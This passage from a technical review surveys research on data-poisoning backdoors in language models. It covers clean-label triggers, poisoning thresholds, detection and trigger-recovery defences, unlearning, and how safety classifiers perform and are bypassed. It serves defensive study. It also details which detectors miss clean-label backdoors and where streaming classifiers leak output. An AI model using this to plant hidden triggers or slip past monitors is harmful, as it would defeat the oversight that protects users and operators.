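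The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour being trained. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) took a model that carries out tasks on a computer and trained it to run a hidden extra command when a trigger was present. In 161 training runs on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Backdoors commonly worked from about 1,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was some 20 times the threshold for a one-word reply.

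Near the threshold, the attack's success depended heavily on chance. In one case, Pallakonda and colleagues trained the same model four times on the same mixture, changing only the random seed, and the success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The training loss was almost identical each time, so someone monitoring it would have had no warning. If the attack studied by Tan and colleagues varies as much, their three runs per configuration are too few to locate a threshold precisely.

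Susceptibility may also differ between model families. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that, in one test of backdoored agents, a small Qwen model did not acquire the backdoor when 16.6% of the data was poisoned, while the Llama models tested were more susceptible. The choice of examples can also matter more than their number. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) found that success on Llama-3-8B ranged from 3% to 80% when the number of poisoned examples was fixed.

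Clean data can still make a backdoored model misbehave less often when the trigger is absent. When Tan and colleagues increased the GPT-3.5 dataset from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, the rate of harmful answers without the trigger fell from about 15% to almost zero. Pallakonda and colleagues similarly found that 31 of 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones ran the hidden command on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 trained on mostly poisoned examples. A company that dilutes suspect data with clean examples may therefore end up with a backdoor that is just as strong and harder to notice.

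Tan and colleagues, like Souly and colleagues, enlarged their fine-tuning datasets mainly with general harmless instructions, while keeping the number of refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples. Their finding that dataset size hardly matters therefore applies to unrelated clean data. In the German experiment by Clarke and colleagues, no backdoor formed when general instructions replaced the similar clean examples, so the kind of clean data can determine whether the same poisoned examples have any effect. A supplier's dataset could pass a test on its own but have a different effect once a company adds its own data, so the mixture needs testing.

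## Finding and removing the backdoor, 2025 to 2026

Each clean-label example is harmless when read alone, so a defender searching the training data has to compare examples with one another. In the attack by Kong and colleagues, every poisoned question contains the same trigger and every poisoned answer starts with the same words, a combination that would rarely occur by chance in unpoisoned data. A defender who misses this pattern, or never had the data, has to work on the trained model instead.

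### Patterns that only show across examples

Tan and colleagues propose two checks but did not test either. One looks for groups of unrelated prompts that all have the same one-word answer, especially prompts that touch on safety. The other looks for a string that appears repeatedly at the start or end of prompts.

It should help to look for repeated phrases in the prompts and repeated openings in the answers together. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 prompts contain a certain odd phrase and 150 of the answers open with the same few words. Neither fact is suspicious alone, since people repeat phrases and many unpoisoned answers open alike. If the two were unrelated, we would expect only 50 × 150 / 10,000 = 0.75 examples to have both. If all 50 prompts with the phrase have answers with that opening, something links the two. A program can count how often each short string and opening occur together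 without knowing the trigger.

Unpoisoned data also contain such links. Translation requests tend to use a few stock phrases, and the answers may open with another, so the program would flag them too. A reviewer then has to read the flagged groups, but this should not take long, because a trigger usually has nothing to do with the question around it, whereas the repeated phrase in a translation request is part of the question. Kong and colleagues concede that their attack needs a slightly longer trigger than they would like, which makes the reviewer's job easier. However, Tan and colleagues warn that an attacker could spread several triggers across the data, so that each appears less often. Counting strings would also miss a trigger that is a writing style.

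Researchers have automated the comparison, though for other attacks. The method in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) starts from examples that an earlier step has marked as suspicious. It groups them into clusters of similar texts, giving most weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare elsewhere. It then treats the most loosely packed cluster as clean and the others as poisoned, assuming that poisoned examples share the same malicious output. The answers in Kong and colleagues' attack would probably be less similar, because they share only an opening and a format and answer different questions. For question-answering data, the method also includes the question in the text it compares, so even Tan and colleagues' examples, which have identical one-word answers, would look less alike.

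*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) compares gradients instead of words. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on that example would move the model's weights. The method, GraCeFul, compresses each gradient to 32 numbers, sorts the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one, on the assumption that an attacker poisons only a small part of the data. This looks better suited to clean-label poisoning, because examples that teach the same association should move the weights in similar directions, even when their text is harmless. The paper appeared five months before Kong and colleagues' attack, so its experiments don't test the method against it. As described, the method also always makes two clusters, so it would discard the smaller cluster even if the dataset were clean.

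The closest evidence comes from text classifiers, where a defence that discarded outliers in the model's internal representations greatly weakened one of the clean-label attacks by You and colleagues. No one appears to have published a similar test on chat-model data with benign prefixes. Such a test would be easy to run, and the attack leaves such a regular pattern that the simplest counts may be enough to detect it.

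### Training a model to output its own trigger

Shen and colleagues train a poisoned model to state its trigger. They call this ability backdoor self-awareness, but they measure only the best of k guesses by the model. They score that guess by its overlap with the real trigger, which is the number of elements the two share divided by the number that appear in either, so a perfect guess scores 1.

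A poisoned model can't produce its trigger when asked directly. Fine-tuning has trained it to give a certain kind of answer after the trigger, and language models that learn a connection in one direction often fail to reproduce it in the other, which is known as the reversal curse. Two poisoned models scored 0 even with many guesses. Shen and colleagues then added a reversed copy of every training example, with the answer as the prompt and the question as the target output. With 200 guesses, the scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042.

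Reinforcement learning made the difference. In each round, the model receives a harmful request without a trigger, a short explanation of backdoors, and an instruction to propose one trigger that might be hidden in it. It makes eight proposals. The training program attaches each proposal to ten harmful requests and sends them to a frozen copy of the poisoned model, and a language model judges the answers. The reward for a proposal is:

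R = E × (1 + L) / 2

E is the share of the ten requests on which the proposal worked. L scores the proposal's length. It is 1 for a single token, falls steadily to about 0.5 at 20 tokens and then drops quickly towards 0. A one-token proposal that works on eight of the ten requests scores 0.8 overall, and a 20-token proposal that works equally well scores 0.61. A short proposal that never works scores 0. These scores can be calculated without knowing the real trigger.

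Training then makes the model more likely to repeat proposals whose reward was above their group's average. At first the model learns almost nothing from this, because nearly every proposal gets a reward close to zero. Shen and colleagues therefore store the rare successes and mix them into later rounds. In a run without the store, the model produced the correct trigger 13 times but never learned to repeat it, and the reward stalled at about 0.3.

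With the store, the reward jumped from near zero to a high level within a few steps for four of the five backdoors tested, including the clean-label one. The final overlap scores ranged from about 0.54 to 1. The lowest score was for a backdoor that produces gibberish, where the model found a shorter version of the trigger that also worked.

### Results on the clean-label backdoor

Shen and colleagues planted their clean-label backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding a short phrase to harmless questions and pairing them with agreeable, harmless answers. They credit the idea to a survey by Zhou and colleagues rather than to Kong and colleagues, whose attack uses the same principle. Shen and colleagues used ordinary words as their trigger, whereas Kong and colleagues optimised theirs.

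To remove the backdoor, they attached the five most promising recovered triggers to harmful requests and paired each request with a refusal. They then retrained the model on about 1,000 of these examples together with the original data. This is a form of unlearning, or further training to remove something a model has learned. They compared this method with three alternatives.

BEEAR, a defence from 2024, searches for a change to the model's internal representations that produces harmful answers to many different requests, then trains the model to answer safely despite that change. It doesn't look for the trigger's words. Gradient search looks for input strings that cause the harmful behaviour, and the defender then trains the model to unlearn those strings. In the third alternative, the model unlearns the guesses of another model trained only on the reversed data.

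| Measure | No defence | BEEAR | Reversed data only | Gradient search | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR with trigger | 67.26% | 41.96% | 68.34% | 49.37% | 5.10% |
| ASR without trigger | 14.25% | 23.00% | 13.50% | 7.75% | 2.25% |
| XSTest | 86.80 | 65.20 | 86.80 | 77.20 | 70.40 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.82 | 39.79 | 44.65 | 44.51 | 44.13 |

Recovering the trigger accurately made a large difference. Gradient search probably did worse because many strings can push a model towards compliance, and unlearning a different string leaves the real trigger mostly intact. BEEAR had done much better against a jailbreak backdoor made with openly harmful answers, cutting the attack success rate (ASR) from 79.39% to 18.23%. It may have done worse on the clean-label backdoor because it searches for a change that produces harmful answers, whereas clean-label training teaches the model only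 to agree, and the two may differ inside the model. BEEAR also raised the ASR without the trigger, leaving the model less safe in that respect.

The successful defence lowered the model's score on XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution, by 16.4 points, but barely changed its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The XSTest scores are consistent with a set of 250 questions, in which case the repaired model handled 41 fewer properly. A company would notice this because its customers would complain about refusals of harmless requests.

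Adding refusals to the training data can't fully explain that loss, because the version trained only on reversed data also saw refusals, attached to the wrong triggers, and its XSTest score did not change. Refusals seem to spread to harmless requests more readily when they are attached to a phrase the model already links with compliance, but this is a guess based on one model.

A defender who still has the training data may be able to avoid the loss. Once they know the trigger, they can search the data for examples that contain it, delete those examples, and fine-tune the original model again. Shen and colleagues did not compare this approach with unlearning. The search would also independently check the recovered trigger, since a correct one should appear in a suspiciously large number of examples.

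The starting ASR of 67.26% may include replies with nothing harmful in them. This matters because the result appears to be a second demonstration that entirely harmless data can plant a strong jailbreak backdoor, which the experiments with one-word replies did not provide. Among the outcomes that Shen and colleagues describe as earning a reward, the one that fits this backdoor is an affirmative reply. If the ASR in the table is based on the same test, a reply could count as a success just by agreeing. Kong and colleagues' experiments showed that the rates of affirmative and harmful replies can differ widely.

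### What the defender has to know and have

The method assumes that the defender knows the kind of harm the attacker wants, though not the trigger. The kind of harm determines which answers the judge should reward. For jailbreak backdoors this is a mild assumption, because a defender can test for compliance with harmful requests. Shen and colleagues used the same instructions for the clean-label backdoor as for the one made with harmful data, so the defender doesn't need to know how the attacker poisoned the data. But a search for jailbreaks would not find a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, so a defender worried about both would have to run the procedure twice.

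The need for access to the poisoned dataset is a more serious restriction. Reinforcement learning failed when Shen and colleagues skipped the training on reversed examples, which come from that dataset. The defence as tested therefore suits a company that fine-tuned the model itself, but someone who downloaded the finished model couldn't repeat it. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that it needs considerably more resources than traditional defences.

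They also tried the reinforcement learning on three other models, but only with a backdoor made from harmful data. The clean-label result comes from one model and one trigger. A longer, optimised string like Kong and colleagues' might be harder for a model to guess, particularly since the reward favours short proposals.

Other ways of recovering triggers have had mixed results. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested an existing scanner that relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their poisoned data and on the distinctive patterns a trigger leaves in a model's attention and output probabilities. The scanner worked on two of four models that had an explicit trigger. It flagged none of 18 models whose bad behaviour depended on the task instead of a particular string, and these scored slightly lower than clean models, with a median of 0.1433 against 0.1685. Benign-prefix backdoors have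 an explicit trigger, so the result on the four models is the relevant one. Because the scanner missed two of them, a negative result is weak evidence that a model has no such backdoor.

### Detectors that examine each request

A company can also leave the backdoor in place and try to block requests that contain the trigger. Shen and colleagues gave their recovered triggers to a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which checked each request for the same phrase or one with a similar meaning. They compared this with three detectors that don't need to know the trigger. Half of the test requests contained the trigger, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

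| Backdoor | ONION | BEAT | Chain-of-Scrutiny | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made with harmful answers | 51.4% | 100.0% | 52.6% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label | 48.9% | 50.4% | 49.4% | 91.63% |

ONION looks for words that don't belong. It uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens w₁, w₂, … w_T, the perplexity is:

exp(−[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)] / T)

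ONION deletes each word in turn and flags the request if one deletion makes the perplexity drop sharply. This works best when the trigger is a single rare word in an otherwise normal sentence. When the trigger is a phrase, deleting one word leaves the rest, so the perplexity stays high. A phrase of ordinary words may not raise the perplexity much at all. ONION performed close to chance on all five backdoors, so its failure has little to do with clean-label training.

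BEAT checks whether an incoming request makes the model comply with a harmful question, called a probe, that it normally refuses. It samples the first few words of the model's answers to the probe alone, then to the probe joined to the request, and measures the distance between the two sets of answers. If the request contains a trigger, the model should comply instead of refusing, and the distance should be large. BEAT perfectly detected the backdoor made with harmful answers. In principle it should also detect the clean-label backdoor, because that trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests too.

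Shen and colleagues do not explain why BEAT failed. The model learned the clean-label trigger on single harmless questions, so the trigger may lose much of its effect in a longer text with a harmful probe attached. But something more systematic seems to have gone wrong, because at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, BEAT caught only 0.8% of the triggered requests, fewer than random flagging at that rate would catch. Triggered requests must have changed the model's answers to the probe less than many ordinary requests did. It would be worth testing BEAT on another clean-label model before giving up on it.

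Chain-of-Scrutiny looks for contradictions by prompting the model for its reasoning and an answer. A second language model then checks whether the reasoning supports the answer and whether the answer matches the one given without reasoning. This can expose a backdoor that forces a wrong answer, since sound reasoning would lead to a different one. But a jailbroken model may reason coherently towards a harmful answer, so there is no contradiction to find. Like ONION, Chain-of-Scrutiny performed near chance on all five backdoors.

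The recovered trigger worked far better, but its 91.63% accuracy may reflect many false alarms. Shen and colleagues also report that it caught 99.25% of triggered requests at a threshold set to give 5% false alarms, which would imply an accuracy of about 97%. Either they calculated the accuracy at a different threshold, or false alarms on the test data were nearer 16%, which would be too many for a service that blocks every flagged request. The guardrail also looks for phrases with a similar meaning, an obvious source of false alarms when the trigger is made of ordinary words. Matching only the exact phrase would cause fewer false alarms, provided the recovered trigger is exactly right.

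### Unusually confident answers

ConfGuard, a detector described by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), monitors the model's output and ignores the request. If every poisoned example has the same target answer, the model sees that answer far more often than any other during training. Wang and colleagues give the case of a model trained for three passes over 10,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. It sees the target 3,000 times and each ordinary answer three times. The model memorises the target and later produces it with almost no uncertainty about any word.

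ConfGuard stops an answer when the model gives 10 consecutive tokens a probability above 0.99 each. This check adds almost nothing to the running time (5.44 seconds per answer, up from 5.42) and needs no second model.

On a Llama model, ConfGuard caught 97% to 99% of backdoored answers on average across three datasets and wrongly flagged 1.65% to 7.77% of normal ones. On a Qwen model, the average false alarm rate reached 18.58% on one dataset, possibly because the model's training data included similar questions.

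Wang and colleagues tested only backdoors that produce a complete fixed string, such as a command or a web address, and did not test a benign-prefix attack. They counted an answer as backdoored only if it contained the whole string. A benign prefix is also fixed, so the model should produce it with similar confidence. But the prefix may end before the tenth token, and the text after it varies with the question, which would tend to reset ConfGuard's count. The count could never reach 10 on Tan and colleagues' one-word reply. A lower limit would catch shorter phrases but cause more false alarms.

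ConfGuard may also flag ordinary refusals, which would make it less useful against jailbreak backdoors. Safe chat models answer harmful requests with stock phrases, and a model may well be more than 99% certain of each word in a standard refusal. The ConfGuard tests used common-sense questions and general chat, so the false-alarm rates are weak evidence of how often it would flag refusals. If it stops most refusals, it can't separate a backdoored answer to a harmful request from a proper one. A defender could exempt known refusal phrases, and should measure the effect on harmful requests before relying on the detector.

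### Adding something new and removing it again

Several defences try to remove a backdoor without finding it. BackFlush, presented by Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, trains the suspect model on some extra harmless data and then makes it unlearn that data. The existing backdoor tends to disappear along with it. To unlearn, BackFlush takes the model's average internal representation h₀ of the extra data and pushes the current representation h in the opposite direction, by minimising:

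1 − cos(h, −h₀)

The cosine is 1 when two directions match and −1 when they are opposite, so this quantity starts at 2 and reaches 0 when the representation has fully reversed. At the same time, the model trains on ordinary data to keep its abilities.

On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the attack success rate fell from between 93% and 99% to below 1%. BEEAR left it at 30% or more. Perplexity on a set of simple stories rose slightly, for example from 5.73 to 6.39 on Mistral-7B, so the models became a little worse at predicting text.

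BackFlush also has a detection step, based on the finding that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. The defender begins training both the suspect model and a clean one on a new artificial backdoor and compares their initial losses. If the suspect's loss is lower by more than a set margin, it probably already has a backdoor. Rachapudi and colleagues say that the method needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect, but this step does need a clean model for comparison. Their test was also easy because the planted backdoors and the new one came from two halves of the same dataset. The suspect model had therefore already been trained on data very similar to the new backdoor, while a real attacker's backdoor could be quite different from it.

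Rachapudi and colleagues cite Kong and colleagues' attack but did not test it. The backdoors they tested produced hate speech, incitement to violence, expressions of sentiment and false news. A benign-prefix backdoor relies on weaknesses in the model's own refusals to produce harmful content, and those weaknesses would remain even if the trigger stopped working. Rachapudi and colleagues also did not measure whether the repaired models still refuse harmful requests, although BackFlush fine-tunes the model twice and Qi and colleagues showed that even ordinary, harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

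*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes a related method that explicitly covers jailbreak backdoors. The defender uses harmful requests and harmful answers to plant a second, dummy backdoor with a known trigger, and includes refusals so that the model stays safe without that trigger. The defender then trains the model to refuse when the known trigger is present. The method relies on the two backdoors sharing internal mechanisms, so that removing one disables the other. It is an open question whether a dummy made with harmful answers shares enough of these mechanisms with a backdoor made from agreeable openings. A dummy that imitates the suspected attack might work better, and would also avoid training the model on harmful text.

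In 115 experiments on models that carry out tasks for users, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that planting a known, harmless backdoor by itself erased about 56% of the original ones. Unlearning the known backdoor then removed almost all of the rest. Models with several backdoors were harder to clean. Fine-tuning erased only about 36% of backdoors planted together in groups of up to four, though removing one known member of a group also removed 52 of 60 others. That is a good result for most purposes, but a defender who doesn't know the triggers can't tell whether any backdoors remain in the model.

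Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* that a jailbreak backdoor planted with openly harmful data survived all seven defences they tried.

### Whether an attacker can make a trigger impossible to learn

Anyone trying to recover a trigger assumes that recovery is possible. In cryptography, someone with a secret key can produce valid signatures that others can't forge, however many they have seen. If an attacker could plant a backdoor with a similar trigger rule, defenders could block each trigger they found without ever working out the rule. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker can't plant such a backdoor when the rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned data.

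Let V(x) be the trigger rule, which is 1 if input x should set off the backdoor and 0 if not. The attacker takes a set of inputs S, labels each according to V, and trains a model on them. For chat models the label is the answer, which is the attacker's chosen output if V(x) = 1 and a normal answer otherwise. Now define h(x) as 1 if the trained model's backdoor fires on x and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the backdoor fails to fire on a share ε₁ of inputs that should trigger it and fires wrongly on a share ε₀ of the rest. Then h disagrees with V at the rate:

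P(h ≠ V) = ε₁ × P(V = 1) + ε₀ × P(V = 0)

If half of all inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 10% of them and fires on 4% of the others, h is wrong 7% of the time. A backdoor that works well is therefore an accurate copy of the rule, and the attacker's training procedure is a way of learning the rule from labelled examples.

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and get an equally accurate copy of the backdoor's rule. If no efficient procedure could learn the rule, the attacker's training couldn't have learned it either, and the backdoor wouldn't work. Hiding a secret key in the rule doesn't help the attacker, because the key can affect the weights only through the same labels.

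Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, the trigger was a high number in one secret position. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models followed the rule with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defenders' copies reached 0.85 to 0.93. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. On new inputs, the attackers' models scored 0.50 to 0.51 and the defenders' copies 0.48 to 0.51, which is chance. Both rules were secret, so secrecy alone didn't protect either of them. Under the hard rule, the attackers' models had memorised many training examples but learned nothing that carried over to new inputs.

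The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples, which defenders usually lack. A defender who has the model can label any input by running the model on it and seeing whether the backdoor fires, but almost no random input will contain the trigger. Kaneko also tested a more realistic setting, using an existing trigger-recovery method to propose likely inputs and the poisoned model's behaviour to label them. When the trigger was one or two strings that had to appear together, this worked as well as perfect labels. It needed more examples for three to eight strings, and with ten it usually did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

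It is less clear whether the theorem covers Kong and colleagues' attack. Kaneko says it covers dirty-label backdoors, and every attack in the experiments pairs the trigger with one fixed hostile sentence. In a classic clean-label attack on a classifier, the label is the same with or without the trigger, so the model doesn't learn the backdoor rule from the labels. Kong and colleagues' answers do depend on the trigger, because only triggered questions get the benign prefix. The theorem therefore seems to cover their backdoor if it is treated as a rule for when the model produces that prefix.

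It doesn't fit as a rule for when the model answers harmful requests, because the proof requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs the attacker uses to judge success. Kong and colleagues train on harmless questions and test on harmful ones, and Kaneko's definition explicitly excludes this difference. In addition, the harmful answers come from the model's earlier training, which the proof doesn't cover.

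Kaneko's theorem excludes poisoned inputs that someone has optimised against the trigger rule, because they could carry information about the rule outside the labels. Kong and colleagues optimise the trigger before they poison anything, then add the finished string to ordinary questions. This seems more like choosing a rule than conveying information about one, and Kaneko lets the attacker choose inputs that carry a trigger pattern. If so, the optimisation alone doesn't put the attack outside the theorem, but Kaneko doesn't discuss this case.

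In Kong and colleagues' attack, one particular string in the prompt triggers the backdoor, so the rule is very easy to learn. Their poisoned dataset had 50 questions with the trigger, and a defender who knew which 50 they were could find the string by reading them. Getting such examples is harder. Kaneko suggests that they come from deliberate attacks by testers and from investigations after an incident, so a company that wants them should keep the requests that led to harmful answers.

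## Classifiers that check prompts and answers in use

Classifiers that check prompts and answers can stop harmful output even if the company never finds the trigger. An attacker can keep harmful text out of the training data, as Kong and colleagues did, but the later request and answer will still contain it.

A backdoor may even make a harmful request easier to catch. People who try to jailbreak an ordinary model often disguise their request so that the model won't refuse it. With a backdoor, the trigger suppresses the refusal, so the user can state the request plainly, and plain requests are the easiest for a prompt classifier to recognise. If the user disguises the request anyway, the trigger may not work on the disguised version.

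### Which classifiers receive the trigger

The trigger could raise or lower a prompt classifier's score. Kong and colleagues optimised their trigger to make a language model agree, and some of that effect might carry over to a classifier built from a language model. But a classifier trained to flag attempted jailbreaks, like the one in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), might give an odd string a higher score.

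A classifier that receives only the answer avoids this problem, because the trigger can affect its score only through what the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer classifier of this kind, built at Anthropic, and lists attacks that add an optimised string to the prompt among those the classifier mitigates.

However, some answers are hard to judge without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could get past the 2025 system by having the model disguise its answers. The researchers replaced the prompt classifier with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then checks the answer in the context of the prompt as the model writes it. This classifier receives the trigger, so a company could run it alongside an answer-only classifier, which the trigger cannot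 directly influence.

The prompt can also distort a classifier's verdict on the answer. *Safety Reconstructed* describes a test that paired each of 250 harmless answers first with a harmless prompt and then with a harmful one. The verdicts should have stayed the same, but with the harmful prompts, LLaDA-Guard's average probability of harm rose by 0.099 and it flagged 15 more answers. This error might help against a backdoor, since the score would already be higher while the model was writing its benign prefix. It would also block some proper refusals, but that does little damage if the user gets a standard refusal instead.

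### Where a classifier can stop the answer

The benign prefix contains nothing harmful to detect, and a good answer to an ordinary question could start the same way. A classifier that scores the answer as the model writes it should give a low score after the prefix and a higher one once harmful text appears.

According to the Qwen3Guard report, existing open classifiers could judge only complete answers. A company using one must either hold the answer until it has been checked or show it and withdraw it later, when the user may already have read it. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking after every sentence, which takes far fewer checks than one per token. If the benign prefix is a single sentence, it passes the first check, and the second or third check covers the harmful text.

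Sharma and colleagues' answer classifier predicts at every token whether the whole answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. Harmless openings are difficult to score this way. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two answers with the same harmless opening, only one of which becomes harmful. If every token gets the label of its whole answer, training pushes the score for the opening towards 50%.

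Their newer classifier avoids this by giving each position in a training example a weight:

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the classifier's score at token t before conversion to a probability, averaged over the last 16 tokens. The sum runs over all positions s in the answer, and τ is set to 1. Suppose a harmful answer scores −4 during its opening and 3 once the harmful text is under way. A token in the harmful part then counts about 1,100 (e⁷) times as much as one in the opening, so training barely penalises the classifier for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless answer, any high score gets most of the weight, which strongly discourages false alarms.

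In use, this classifier keeps a running average so that one odd token doesn't stop an answer. Suppose each new token makes up 10% of the average, and the average is −4 when the prefix ends. If every harmful token then scores 4, the average passes zero at the seventh. A longer prefix with the same scores would not delay this, because the average would still start from −4. Other classifiers use a simpler rule. The base version of *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) flags an answer if one token reaches a probability of 0.91 or three in a row reach 0.86.

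In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured how early such a classifier can stop a harmful answer. They labelled the harmful words in about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers and trained a monitor that stops an answer after flagging k tokens as harmful. It stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their length and more than 80% within the first 30%. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of stopped answers that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%.

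Training on partial answers greatly reduced false alarms. When Li, Sheng and colleagues applied a 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on complete answers to unfinished ones, it wrongly stopped 37% of the harmless answers. Their own monitor of the same size, which had this training, stopped about 2%.

The harmful words in their data were spread fairly evenly through the answers. A backdoored answer starts with a benign prefix, so the monitor would probably stop it somewhat later. In a similar example of theirs, the answer condemns poaching and then gives instructions for it, and the monitor detected the change.

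By the time a classifier acts, the user may have read the prefix and a few words of harmful text. A company can prevent this by showing the answer with a short delay. It should also test the software that stops the answer, because an error in Sharma and colleagues' system let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the text, enough for several sentences of instructions.

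### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published the most thorough tests of classifiers in use, and it developed the classifiers it tested. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, and had a language model write training examples from it. They offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting the protected model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

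About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours testing the prototype. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to use it.

An improved version, covering chemical weapons, was far more practical. In an automated test using kinds of attack left out of the classifiers' training, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safety training alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Wrongful refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

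Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed by checking traffic in two stages. In their final system, a probe (a very simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations) scores every exchange. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores. The table compares four systems. A serious vulnerability is a method that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

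| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates its overhead at roughly 1% if it were guarding Claude Opus 4. The security gain is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable per attempt, testers would still find at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities in the last system about 15% of the time.

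Anthropic also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the 2025 design refused 0.073% of traffic, so refusals fell by only about a third.

None of these systems is unbreakable. Anthropic acknowledges that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation. Expert testers outside the programme found others against the two-stage system without the probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. No tester found a universal jailbreak against the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing.

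These classifiers also cover only a narrow range of harms. Kong and colleagues took their test requests from AdvBench, which covers many others, such as malware and fraud. A classifier for chemical weapons would not flag most of these requests, and a broader one might well catch fewer harmful requests or cause more false alarms.

### How open classifiers handle unfamiliar prompts

Anyone who doesn't use Anthropic's models has to choose from other classifiers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) independently tested ten open ones on 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. Qwen3Guard-8B did best, with an overall accuracy of 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public collections to 33.8% on 145 prompts that were mostly written to be harmful in new ways.

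Part of that drop comes from the mix of prompts. The public set included 500 harmless prompts, which are easy to classify correctly, while the new set included only 10. But even if Qwen3Guard-8B classified every harmless public prompt correctly, it caught at least 85% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. Young suspects that some classifiers were trained on the public prompts. The new prompts may also be harder, since many present the request as business or research.

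The Llama Guard models caught 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful prompts. This is surprisingly low, given that the Qwen3Guard report gives Llama Guard 3 8B an average F1 score of 79.4 on seven sets of prompts. Young used custom system prompts and a set of rules to interpret each classifier's output, which may explain some of the difference. Two other classifiers sometimes wrote harmful content instead of giving a verdict. A company can guard against this by never showing a classifier's output to users.

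Young tested only prompts, and answers may be harder to classify. HaloGuard 2.0's developers compared the two tasks on three collections with labels for both, and found answers harder on all three for models of the same size. Results in the Qwen3Guard report are more mixed. WildGuard, for example, scored 88.9 on prompts and 75.4 on answers in one collection, but 80.7 on prompts and 83.2 on answers in another.

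The main lesson for a company worried about backdoors is to test its classifiers on newly written requests. AdvBench has been public for years, so a classifier that blocks every request in it may still miss many harmful requests from real users.

### The missing test on a clean-label backdoor

No one appears to have published a test of a clean-label backdoored chat model with a classifier checking its prompts or answers. Kong and colleagues screened only the training data. Shen and colleagues checked incoming prompts, but they instructed their guardrail to look for the trigger and ignore whether the request was harmful.

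The closest evidence is a comparison by Sharma and colleagues on a sample of prompts from their human testers. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and one with safety training to about 14%. Adding a prompt classifier cut the rate to 2%, and also adding an answer classifier cut it to 0.5%. Nearly all the protection on these prompts came from the classifiers, which a backdoor in the model would not remove.

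The comparison doesn't give a success rate for a backdoored model, because none of the prompts contained a trained-in trigger. The testers had also often reworded the questions to sound innocent. Safety training would probably have prevented harmful answers more often if the requests had been worded plainly, so a trigger that disabled it would have more effect on such requests.

A direct test would need few resources and would show whether the trigger affects the classifier and how much harmful text the model writes before the classifier stops it.

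A probe must be tested separately because it relies on the activations of the backdoored model. Zhang and colleagues' probe still recognised harmful text after harmless fine-tuning, which is encouraging, but that model had no backdoor. In Anthropic's final system, an exchange that the probe passes never reaches the larger classifier. If a backdoor changed the activations enough to make the probe pass a harmful exchange, the larger classifier could not catch it.

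### Backdoors in the classifier itself

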